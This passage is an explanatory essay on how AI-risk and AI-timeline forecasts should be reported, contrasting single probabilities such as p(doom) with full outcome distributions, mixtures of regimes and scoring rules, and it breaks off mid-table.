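# Reporting full outcome distributions instead of single probabilities for AI risk questions

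## What a forecast can report and what one number leaves out

A probabilistic forecast gives the chances of the different possible answers to a question about the future. Forecasts about artificial intelligence rarely reach the public in that form. A researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century (often called "p(doom)", for probability of doom) at 20%, or gives 2032 as the median year for some capability, and other people repeat the number without the fuller belief it summarizes. If a forecaster's probabilities cluster tightly around 2032, naming that year conveys most of what matters. But other forecasters' beliefs are lopsided, fall into two separate clusters, or depend on some fact nobody knows yet, such as whether governments will slow the technology down. People who think about forecasting disagree about what those forecasters should report.

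### Events and quantities

An event question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, resolves yes or no. A quantity question, such as the year in which AI will first be able to do all office work, has a number or a date for its answer. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, opens with an old-fashioned weather forecast, "a high of 40 with a chance of rain", which covers both a quantity (the temperature) and an event (rain).

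An event question has only two possible outcomes, so a single probability covers both. If the forecaster gives 19% to yes, the other 81% goes to no. For a quantity question, such as the year something will happen, the forecaster has to spread the 100% over every possible answer, which produces an outcome distribution. A single year taken from that distribution is a summary, and readers can't reconstruct the distribution from it.

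Forecasters usually draw an outcome distribution as either a density or a cumulative distribution. The density curve is higher where outcomes are more likely, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the answer falls between them. For a question about when something will happen, the cumulative distribution gives the probability that it happens by each date. This curve rises from 0 towards 100%, steeply where the density is high and hardly at all where it is low. It also turns one quantity question (when will it happen?) into many event questions (will it happen by 2030? by 2031?).

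Reading the cumulative distribution from probability to date gives the quantiles. The 10% quantile is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance, and the 50% quantile is the median. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. The mode is the date with the highest density.

For a symmetrical curve with one hump, the mean, median and mode are the same date and it makes no difference which one a forecaster reports. They come apart when the distribution has skew, meaning that one tail stretches further than the other. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord from March 2026, gives a real case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was then forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The peak of Kokotajlo's curve was in 2028, yet the chance of arrival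 by that point was only 27%. The median was 2030. The middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, and a tail that long pulls the mean later than the median. So "2028", "2030" and some later year would all have been honest one-number reports of the same belief. (Kokotajlo's forecast moved a good deal earlier in November 2026. It is the shape that matters here.)

### Regimes and mixtures

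A regime is a state of the world, such as a deliberate slowdown of AI development, under which the forecast would be markedly different. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Their forecast covers only one regime because it was made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who gives a slowdown a 40% chance and thinks it would push arrival past 2027 can give that year an overall probability of at most 60%, even if they are certain of arrival in 2027 without a slowdown.

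To get from separate regimes to one overall forecast, the forecaster weights each regime's distribution by the probability of the regime and adds them up. The result is a mixture. (The same operation can pool the forecasts of several people, with a weight for each person instead of each regime.)

In the two-regime date example, a made-up forecaster gives half the weight to each of two regimes. In the first, the arrival date of some AI capability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 2029 with a standard deviation of 1 year, so about two thirds of that regime's probability falls within a year of 2029. In the second, the capability arrives around 2045, with a standard deviation of 4 years.

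The forecast's mean is 2037, halfway between the two centres. Its median is 2032.2, which is 3.2 standard deviations after the early centre and 3.2 standard deviations before the late one, so the early hump has as much probability after that point as the late hump has before it. The forecaster thinks the event is unlikely to happen in either year. Calendar 2032 gets about 0.1% and 2037 about 0.9%, compared with about 17% for 2029 and 5% for 2045.

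The gap appears as a long flat stretch in the cumulative distribution, which is at 49% when 2031 begins and still only 51% when 2037 begins. This makes the median very sensitive to small shifts in weight between the two regimes. If the forecaster shifts five points to the early regime, making the split 55 to 45, the median drops to early 2030. If the five points go the other way, the median rises to the second half of 2039. The mean moves by less than a year in either case. Someone who saw only the median go from 2030 to 2039 would suppose the forecaster had dramatically changed their mind, when they had shifted just ten points of weight from one regime to the other.

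Giving a range along with the median helps only partly. In the example, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 2028, 2032 and 2048. These show that the forecast is wide and has a long right tail, but a reader would probably picture a single lopsided hump with 2032 to one side of its peak.

### When two regimes make two peaks

The date example is bimodal, meaning its density has two separate peaks. Many other forecasts built from two regimes have only one peak.

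Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, examined the standard classroom claim that the heights of men and women together form a curve with two peaks. In US survey data, men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations a little under 3 inches. Despite this difference between the groups, an equal mix of two normal curves with those values had a single peak.

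The rule for the simplest case goes back to 1904. An equal mix of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This follows from the shape of a normal curve, which bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards everywhere else. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a dip. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the halfway point and their sum peaks there.

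Even past the threshold, the dip between the peaks is slight at first. Schilling and colleagues calculate that it reaches a depth of 36% only when the means are about three standard deviations apart. Unequal weights usually raise the threshold. With a 30 to 70 split and equal standard deviations, two peaks appear only once the means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

A forecaster might expect an AI capability around 2030 without a slowdown and around 2035 with one, give the two scenarios equal weight, and use a standard deviation of 3 years for each. The means are 5 years apart, and they would have to be more than 6 years apart for the combined curve to have two peaks. The published curve would therefore have one smooth hump that peaks in the middle of 2032, and readers couldn't tell from it that the forecast depends on a policy decision. A single hump is thus poor evidence that the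 forecaster has only one scenario in mind.

### Three different spreads

"Uncertainty" can mean at least three things here, and a wide band on a chart could show any of them. The first is the width of one person's outcome distribution, as in the date example. The second is one person's distribution over risk levels, which comes up with event questions. The third is how much different people's forecasts differ.

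Distributions over risk levels need the most explaining. Take another made-up forecaster, who gives 25% to a world where the risk of catastrophe is 70%, and 75% to a world where the risk is 2%. Call this the two-regime risk example. The overall probability of catastrophe is

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 2% = 17.5% + 1.5% = 19%.

The forecaster in the example thinks the risk of catastrophe is either 70% or 2%, so neither possible world has a 19% risk. But 19% is still the right answer to "how likely is a catastrophe?" In 1,000 situations like this one, 250 would be the dangerous kind, and 175 of those would end in catastrophe. The other 750 would add 15 catastrophes, for a total of 190, or 19%. More than nine tenths of that total comes from the dangerous world. The overall probability is always the mean of the risk levels. Their median here is 2%, which is a fair description of the likelier world but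 would be a bad number to bet with.

The 19% leaves out how the forecaster's belief divides between 70% and 2%. This division is called a second-order distribution, a distribution over probabilities, whereas a first-order distribution puts probabilities on the outcomes themselves. Baron, in *Second-Order Probabilities and Belief Functions* (1987), interprets the "true" probability as the one a person would assign if they had certain further information, whether from reflection, calculation, other people or ordinary evidence. This makes sense of the phrase "the probability that the true probability is 70%", which can sound like nonsense because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In the risk example, the further information is which of the two worlds is real.

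On this reading, a distribution over risk levels depends on which facts the forecaster imagines learning. If a forecaster who puts the risk at 19% could learn everything, including the outcome, the risk would become either 0%, with 81% probability, or 100%, with 19% probability. If the forecaster learned only whether a treaty gets signed, the same 19% might split into equal chances of a 30% risk and an 8% risk. So anyone who reports a distribution over risk levels also has to say which facts they imagined learning.

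The division matters most when new evidence is expected. The next toss has a 50% probability of heads both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which. After one toss, that probability is still 50% for the fair coin, but it is 0 or 100% for the trick coin. The resilience of a probability is how little new evidence would change it. The 19% in the risk example has very little resilience to evidence about which world is real.

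Disagreement among forecasters is different from the uncertainty each forecaster has. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) compared the two using a survey that, unusually, asked economic forecasters for both a best guess and probabilities over ranges of inflation and growth. Economists had often used disagreement among best guesses as a measure of uncertainty, but Zarnowitz and Lambros point out that forecasters can each be sure or unsure whether or not they agree. In the survey, disagreement tended to understate how uncertain the individual forecasters were.

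The spread of opinion in a group can understate how unsure its members are. If ten people all held the forecast in the date example and each reported its median, all ten would answer early 2032, even though each was torn between dates 16 years apart. The spread can also overstate their uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. That 250-fold gap shows how much the two groups disagreed, but it doesn't show that anyone in either group was unsure.

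### Rewarding an honest forecast

How a forecast will be checked affects what forecasters have reason to report. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the answer is known. The rule is proper if forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a larger expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The Brier score for an event question is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone believes 19% and reports p, their expected penalty is 0.19 × (1 − p)² + 0.81 × p² = 0.154 + (p − 0.19)². The expected penalty is 0.154 for reporting 19%, 0.183 for reporting 2% (the figure for the more likely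 world), and 0.414 for reporting 70%. Proper scores also exist for dates and other quantities.

Distributions over risk levels are harder to score. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a rule that would reward honest reports of such distributions as the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, and concluded that there seems to be none. The risk example illustrates why, since the question resolves yes or no and neither answer reveals whether the risk was 70% or 2%. Someone torn between those levels, with an average of 19%, and someone convinced the risk is 19% expect a "yes" equally often, so any given report has the same expected score for both of them.

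### Four views on what to report

People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what a forecaster should report. Supporters of a single probability want one number for each event question, because that number already accounts for every regime and is the part that can be tested against outcomes. For AI dates, Forethought favors publishing the full distribution, because any one year picked from a wide and skewed distribution will mislead the people who plan around it. Advocates of forecasts by regime want a separate forecast for each regime along with the regime's probability, so that readers who disagree about the odds of a slowdown can substitute their own. Lohn argues that precise probabilities suit AI catastrophe badly because ignorance outweighs randomness, and would have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is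 against.

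## The case for a single probability

Supporters of a single probability start from what people do with a forecast. Take the forecaster in the risk example, who gives 25% to a world with a 70% risk of catastrophe and 75% to a world with a 2% risk, and suppose a government asks this forecaster whether to buy a safeguard. The safeguard costs $10 billion. If the catastrophe comes, it prevents $100 billion of damage. If not, it does nothing. Its average saving is $70 billion in the dangerous world and $2 billion in the safer one, so the expected saving is

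0.25 × $70 billion + 0.75 × $2 billion = $19 billion.

That is nearly twice the price, so the government should buy. A second forecaster, who is sure the risk is 19%, would multiply 19% by $100 billion, get the same $19 billion and give the same advice.

### One number is enough for a bet

The match between the two forecasters doesn't depend on the particular figures. Let m be the mean of the risk levels, a the value of an option if the event happens, and b its value if it doesn't. In a world with risk p, the option is worth pa + (1 − p)b on average. Averaging over the worlds replaces p with m, because p is only multiplied by constants. The result is ma + (1 − m)b, which depends on the risk levels only through their mean. The values a and b don't have to be sums of money. A very cautious planner can count a catastrophe as a thousand times worse than the bill for the damage and will still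 need only m.

Betting on the median of 2% instead is costly. A forecaster who sold a $2 contract in each of 1,000 situations like the risk example, each paying $100 if a catastrophe followed, would take in $2,000 and could expect to pay out $19,000. (Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, but the same arithmetic applies to spending on prevention.)

The formula assumes that a and b are the same in every world. If the safeguard works only in the safer world, it removes 1.5 of the 19 percentage points and saves $1.5 billion on average, far less than it costs. If it works only in the dangerous world, it removes 17.5 points and is well worth buying. The 19% alone can't distinguish these cases. Asking for a separate probability for each option solves this: 19% without the safeguard, and with it either 17.5% in the first case or 1.5% in the second. This requires more questions, but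 each still needs only a single probability.

The mean is harder to accept when nearly all of it comes from the part of the distribution that the forecaster knows least about. One sceptic of single figures for AI risk imagines a cosmologist who is asked how likely it is that our universe is a simulation whose operators will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea, and so spreads the probability evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, giving a 1% chance that the risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. The median risk is 10⁻⁵⁰. The mean is about 0.43%, or 1 in 230, and nine tenths of it comes from the range between 10% and 100%.

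The cosmologist would be horrified to read "1 in 230" in a newspaper, but the figure follows from the distribution, which gives a 1% chance that the risk is above 10%. If the cosmologist doesn't believe that, the mistake is in the even spread, and printing the whole curve would only show the same mistake in more detail. Other people conclude that ignorance this deep shouldn't be expressed as a probability at all, and some of them use belief functions, which can leave weight uncommitted between yes and no.

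### No score can reward an honest split

A forecaster could still publish the split between 70% and 2% alongside the 19%, but no score would reward them for doing it honestly. The way Bengs and colleagues set up the problem makes for a short proof. A forecaster reports some distribution R over risk levels, the event happens or it doesn't, and a scoring rule gives a penalty, S(R, yes) or S(R, no). If the forecaster's own belief is the distribution Q, they can work out their expected penalty by averaging over yes and no at each risk level and then averaging over the risk levels in Q. As with the safeguard, only the mean m of Q survives, and the expected penalty is

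m × S(R, yes) + (1 − m) × S(R, no).

So two forecasters whose beliefs, Q₁ and Q₂, are different distributions with the same mean expect the same penalty for any given report. Under a strictly proper rule, the first forecaster would expect a lower penalty for reporting Q₁ than for reporting Q₂, and the second would expect the reverse. Both can't be true, so no strictly proper rule exists for distributions over risk levels.

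One obvious scoring rule makes matters worse. It averages the Brier scores of all the risk levels in the report, using the forecaster's own weights. In the risk example, reporting a flat 19% has an expected penalty of 0.154, while reporting the honest split has an expected penalty of 0.241, because the rule adds the variance of the reported distribution, 0.087. Someone who believes in the split therefore gets a lower expected penalty by reporting the flat 19%. Machine-learning researchers have tried to repair rules like this by adding a term that pulls reports towards an even spread. The width of the report then depends on the strength of that term, and two forecasters with the same mean still have the same best report.

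That leaves rules that are proper but not strictly proper, such as the Brier score of the mean. It depends only on the mean, so every split with a mean of 19% scores the same. Bengs and colleagues also state a theorem that would rule out many of these rules, including any continuous one whose penalty falls exactly when the mean probability of the actual outcome rises. The theorem can't be right as stated, since the Brier score of the mean fits that description and is proper. The case for a single number doesn't need the theorem, though, because a rule under which an honest report is only one of several equally good options gives nobody a reason to work out the split with care.

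The proof applies only to questions that resolve once, such as whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. If the same risk could be run twice, the chance of two catastrophes would be 12.3% for the forecaster torn between 70% and 2%, but only 3.6% for the one settled on 19%. A score based on both runs could then distinguish the two forecasters, just as repeated flips can show whether a coin is biased.

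### P(doom) as a rough signal

People usually encounter a single probability of AI catastrophe under the name p(doom). Writers on internet forums were using the term by 2010, and it spread widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Its defenders don't claim much precision for it. The host of a debate show who asks every guest for a p(doom) thinks the answer carries about one bit of information, which is whether the guest is between 10% and 90% or confident one way or the other. That bit can matter a good deal. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on the show, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and the host thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

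A number also makes clear how much risk someone expects, which politeness can hide. Some safety researchers who privately expect AI to kill everyone are cheerful in person, and when someone asks them how high the risk is, they say "high", which a climate scientist might also say about climate change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for two decades and whom some people wrongly credit with inventing the term "p(doom)", is one of its best-known objectors. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he gives five reasons to drop it. First, people need to know the risk given some course of action, not the overall risk. Second, two people with the same number may expect very different outcomes. Third, the underlying intuitions are rough, and turning them into numbers may distort them. Fourth, most people have no training in calibration (matching stated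 probabilities to how often things happen). Fifth, people in practice use the number as a badge of identity, like a "weird astrological sign". Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

The first objection repeats the point about the safeguard, and giving one probability per option answers it. The objection also matters in conversation, where someone may give a low p(doom) because they think the technology is so dangerous that governments are bound to slow it down, and a listener will take the low number to mean that there is no need to slow it down. The second objection is also correct, but it would apply to any short answer, including a policy. The point about training affects how far to trust a number, but it is less clear that untrained people do better with words, since "unlikely" means different things to different speakers.

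Readers who replied to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also found problems with the substitute question. It treats prevention as all or nothing, but any real policy would leave some risk, so the answer depends on whether the speaker would accept a 10% chance of extinction or insist on 1%. One reader, who works on preventing AI takeover, thought it would be crazy to discuss the subject without ever giving a bottom-line probability. This reader's main complaint about p(doom) was that "doom" can mean an AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of everything valuable in the future, and these have quite different probabilities.

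I think the most serious complaint about p(doom) is that, in casual use, it often doesn't refer to a defined event. A person who expects AI to kill 99.999% of people and keep a few thousand alive could truthfully put the chance of extinction near zero. Some people have the next ten years in mind and others the whole century. The arguments for a single probability are about a defined event that either happens or doesn't.

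### An estimate that fell to 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its probabilities about AI. It put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, once human-level AI existed, at about 15%. A health economist submitted an essay that estimated the chance at 1.6% and argued that the usual practice of quoting a mean had misled everyone. Readers argued about this challenge to the single probability at length and with unusual care.

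The economist borrowed the structure of the estimate from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy.
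4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each of the six steps a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities together. The result was about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to about 10%.

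To fit the Future Fund's question, the economist assumed the AI would be invented and added a step to exclude its deliberate use for mass killing. Forty-two people from online forums where AI risk is a regular topic then gave a probability for each step. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, close to the fund's existing estimate.

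The economist then ran a simulation. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers to get the risk in one possible world. (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to argue that the absence of visible aliens is not very surprising.) The computer repeated this 5,000 times. Roughly a third of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, about half had a risk below 3%, and 7.6% had a risk above 35%. The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds in all 5,000 worlds.

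### Why the headline fell

To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds (a 70% risk is odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. In the risk example, the odds are 2.33 and 0.0204, so their geometric mean is 2.33^0.25 × 0.0204^0.75 = 0.067, or a probability of about 6%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 19%.

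The difference arises because very small numbers pull a geometric mean down sharply. If the risk in the safer world were 0.02% instead of 2%, the overall probability would fall only from 19% to 17.5%, but the geometric mean would fall from 6% to 0.2%.

One reader of the contest essay showed that 1.6% couldn't be the overall probability. If 7.6% of worlds have a risk of more than 35%, those worlds alone contribute more than 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7 percentage points, so the total would be above 1.6% even if all the other worlds were safe.

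The essay attributed the low figure to a property of risk estimates with several uncertain steps that people find hard to grasp. One low draw makes the whole product low, and a high draw later can't make up for it, because even a draw of 100% leaves the product unchanged. This explains well why most of the simulated worlds were safe, but it isn't a reason to lower the betting odds, because the mean of the product equals the product of the means when the steps are independent.

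If each step in a two-step chain has a 50% probability, the chain has a 25% probability. Suppose instead that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four possible products are then 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are well below 25%, but the mean of all four is exactly 25%.

| | Risk example | Two-step chain | 5,000 simulated worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
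| Arithmetic mean | 19% | 25% | 9.65% |
| Median | 2% | 9% | about 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | 13% | 1.6% |

The survey data support this. A reader predicted that the arithmetic mean of the simulated worlds, 9.65%, would be almost the same as the result of averaging the answers for each step and multiplying those averages. The economist calculated that result as 9.74%, so the 5,000 rounds of simulation had barely changed the betting odds. The drop from 9.65% to 1.6% came entirely from the choice of average. The original 18.7% was higher only because the economist had averaged the answers for each step using the geometric mean of odds before multiplying, which happened to raise the product.

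The economist replied that both kinds of mean were summaries of the distribution, that the preference for the geometric one was weak, and that the essay's real subject was the distribution itself. Geometric means of odds have serious defenders as a way of pooling forecasts from different people, but that is a separate problem. For one person's possible worlds, exactly one of which is real, they lead to bad decisions. In another reader's example, someone wins a game if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances. The probability of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the mean is 25%. A bet that gains $80 on a win and costs $20 on a loss is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, at which the same bet would appear to lose $11 on average.

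### Independent steps and missing routes

The mean of a product equals the product of the means only if the steps are independent, and the simulation made them independent by shuffling different people's answers together. One critic imagined two respondents, one who answers 10% to all six questions and another who answers 99%. The first respondent's overall risk is one in a million and the second's is 94%. If each has an even chance of being right, the risk is 47%. Shuffling their answers produces mostly combinations that neither of them believes, with some steps at 10% and others at 99%, and lowers the mean to 2.6%.

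The economist answered that the survey responses were only weakly correlated from step to step, and then checked by multiplying each respondent's own six answers without shuffling. This raised the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. The economist thought an error of this size didn't matter much for a quantity that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. But 17.3%, the relevant figure for betting odds, is slightly above the 15% the fund had started with.

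A few extreme answers also pulled the geometric mean down considerably. When the economist, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Other critics objected to the chain itself. In Carlsmith's model, every step has to happen before there is a catastrophe, so each extra step can only lower the estimated risk. Some of the steps may not be necessary. People might build dangerous AI out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and somebody might deploy an unsafe system even if safe ones were easy to make. One could also list six things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. If each had a 60% chance, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving, whereas six steps to catastrophe at 60% each would give about a 5% risk of catastrophe. Survey respondents who are reluctant to give answers far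 from 50% will therefore produce a low risk when asked about steps to catastrophe and a high one when asked about conditions for survival.

The economist agreed that the structure deserved its own study, but said a literature search had found only one quantified model of AI risk, Carlsmith's. Critics who saw many routes to disaster hadn't yet produced a model anyone could calculate with. A shortened, four-step version of Carlsmith's model produced fewer very low-risk worlds and left the geometric mean about the same. The economist also conceded that the result covered only one kind of catastrophe, and reworded the essay where it had implied more. The reply about the missing alternatives is fair, but removing two steps from one route doesn't test what happens when there are several routes, so the objection stands.

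### What the 19% leaves out

The contest essay was right that finding out which of the possible worlds is real can be very valuable, though its headline obscured this. A single probability doesn't show that value because it leaves out resilience, or how much the probability is likely to change with new evidence.

Suppose researchers devise a test that raises an alarm 80% of the time in the dangerous world of the risk example and 20% of the time in the safer one. An alarm is then four times likelier in the dangerous world. Before the test, the odds of being in that world are 1 to 3. After an alarm they are 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57%, and the overall risk becomes

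0.57 × 70% + 0.43 × 2% ≈ 41%.

If there is no alarm, the risk falls to about 7%. A forecaster who is settled on 19% and doesn't think the world could be either of these two would learn nothing from the test and stay at 19%.

The two forecasters gave the same advice about the safeguard, but they should give different advice about research. Without further information, the government buys the safeguard for $10 billion. If it first learned for certain which world it was in, it would buy the safeguard only in the dangerous one and accept an expected loss of $2 billion in the safer one. Its expected cost would be 0.25 × $10 billion + 0.75 × $2 billion, or $4 billion, so the knowledge is worth up to $6 billion. Even the imperfect test is worth $1.8 billion, but neither the knowledge nor the test is worth anything to the forecaster settled on 19%.

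The economist similarly concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low and less on refining its average. The most promising step in the adapted model to study was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI before it took over. Answers to that question differed considerably between the safe and dangerous simulated worlds, and it was also the question on which experts and other respondents disagreed most.

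In a July 2020 post called *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis suggested a way to give a single probability while conveying how uncertain it is. People who don't trust their own estimate tend to make it vaguer, saying "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely" when their best guess is 12%. Lewis argues that this makes the estimate less accurate without telling the listener how unsure the speaker is. Someone who enters 10% instead of 12% for the chance of a famine carries an error of a sixth into every later calculation. In research on forecasting tournaments, even mediocre forecasters scored worse when researchers rounded their probabilities into seven bins. Rounding to the nearest 10% worsened the best forecasters' scores but did not detectably worsen those of ordinary forecasters, though Lewis suspects the studies were too small to detect a slight loss.

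Alternatively, a forecaster can report the 12% and add how far it is likely to move. They might say "12%, but with five more hours on this I'd expect to shift by six points", or give a range for what a panel of excellent forecasters would conclude. The forecaster can test the first kind of statement by spending the five hours. In a 2022 post, Lewis used this idea to argue that people should stop deliberating once their estimate is resilient, even if it is far from certain.

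This gives supporters of a single probability an answer to the loss of information that the impossibility proof doesn't rule out. If the forecaster in the risk example is asked for more information than the 19%, they can say that the test has a 35% chance of raising an alarm, and that they would put the risk at 41% if it did and 7% if it didn't. They don't have to publish a distribution over risk levels, which can't be checked against any outcome. The 35% is an ordinary probability that can be scored with the Brier score as soon as the test is over. Either the 41% or the 7%, depending on the test result, can be scored when the catastrophe question resolves.

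## The case for reporting the whole distribution

A single probability is enough to decide whether to take a bet on an event that either happens or doesn't, but no single number is enough for every decision that depends on a date. The two-regime date example gives half its weight to arrival around 2029 and half to around 2045. Suppose a project is useful only if it finishes before the capability arrives. Its chance of finishing too late is 49% if it ends at the start of 2031 and 55% if it ends at the start of 2040. The nine extra years add only six percentage points of risk, which a reader couldn't work out from the median of 2032 or the mean of 2037. Other projects will end on other dates, and only the cumulative distribution gives the risk for each one.

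### Why the distribution should be wide

In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should hold a wide distribution over when AI will transform the world. One reason is that intelligent, well-informed people disagree about the date by decades. Ord points out that when equals disagree, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. Anyone with a narrow range has to think this very unlikely of the people whose estimates fall outside it. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no individual is in a good position to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

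The other reason to report the whole distribution is that the experts themselves are unsure. Ord shows three forecasts from 2023, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians differed greatly, but the curves overlapped considerably and had the same general shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast for a reader to adopt.

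*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions about AI every month. On questions where panelists could express their uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation and the forecasters' own uncertainty made up 49%. The whole panel's combined distribution would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical panelist's distribution. Most of these questions were about quantities such as the share of work hours that AI assists, so the split could be different for arrival dates.

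One reader who replied to Ord gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and had already considered how far to defer to other people. Deferring made this reader's distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but also raised the chance of a very early date. The reader still thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. This is compatible with Ord's argument, which doesn't specify who counts as an equal and so constrains the width of a forecast more than its center.

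### What each summary leaves out

Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030. People who hear "2028" will think Kokotajlo expected the AI to arrive that year, but the forecast put the odds at nearly 3 to 1 against its arriving by then. The peak also depends on the scale used for time. The same forecast peaks later on a logarithmic scale of years from now, which suits a wait that could last one year or a hundred. The median and other quantiles stay at the same dates whichever scale one uses.

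Reporting only the median also misleads readers, because it makes the forecast seem more precise than it was. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean between three and five. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within about a year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25 years.

The mean depends heavily on distant dates that forecasters have little basis for telling apart. If the last 10% of the probability had an average date of 2200 instead of 2060, the mean would be 14 years later, but the peak and the median wouldn't change. Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, had a tail that long, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2195.

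Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later terms. Ord imagines explaining this to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast but thinks it is a much better summary than "four years". The conclusion undersells the forecast considerably, because a 63% chance within two presidential terms is a strong claim that many experts would have rejected.

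Ord's own distribution is wider. It forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord again argued for broad timelines and still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

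Ord believes that many people who argue about short and long timelines are describing different parts of similar probability distributions. On his distribution, someone worried about AI is right that it could transform the world in a few years, in the sense that the chance is large enough to matter. Someone more cautious is also right that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of arrival by 2030, while Ord's distribution puts it at 10% to 20%. Their milestones aren't identical, but people that far apart on the same milestone would disagree about the world even if their distributions overlapped a lot.

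### Two, three or five numbers

Few people will study a curve, and one reader told Ord that explaining a distribution to most friends would take an hour. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of the median year. For a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the suggested sentence is that experts think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to become feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. A longer version adds that the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

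Adamczewski also offers a shorter version, in which full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This loses too much, because it omits the one in five chance of an earlier date, which would leave the least time to prepare. For general audiences, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This has the same form as Adamczewski's longer sentence but gives no percentages, so "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 30%.

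Another reader proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, much as American colleges publish a range of test scores for the students they admit. In the date example, these are 2029, 2032 and 2045. The first and last are exactly the centers of the two regimes, but a reader can't tell that from the three numbers. A fuller version would add the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are late 2027 and 2050. Readers could then get a better picture of the distribution by dividing the probability between each pair of neighboring dates by the number of years between them.

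| Part of the date example | Probability | Length | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% quantile | 20% | 1.3 years | 16% |
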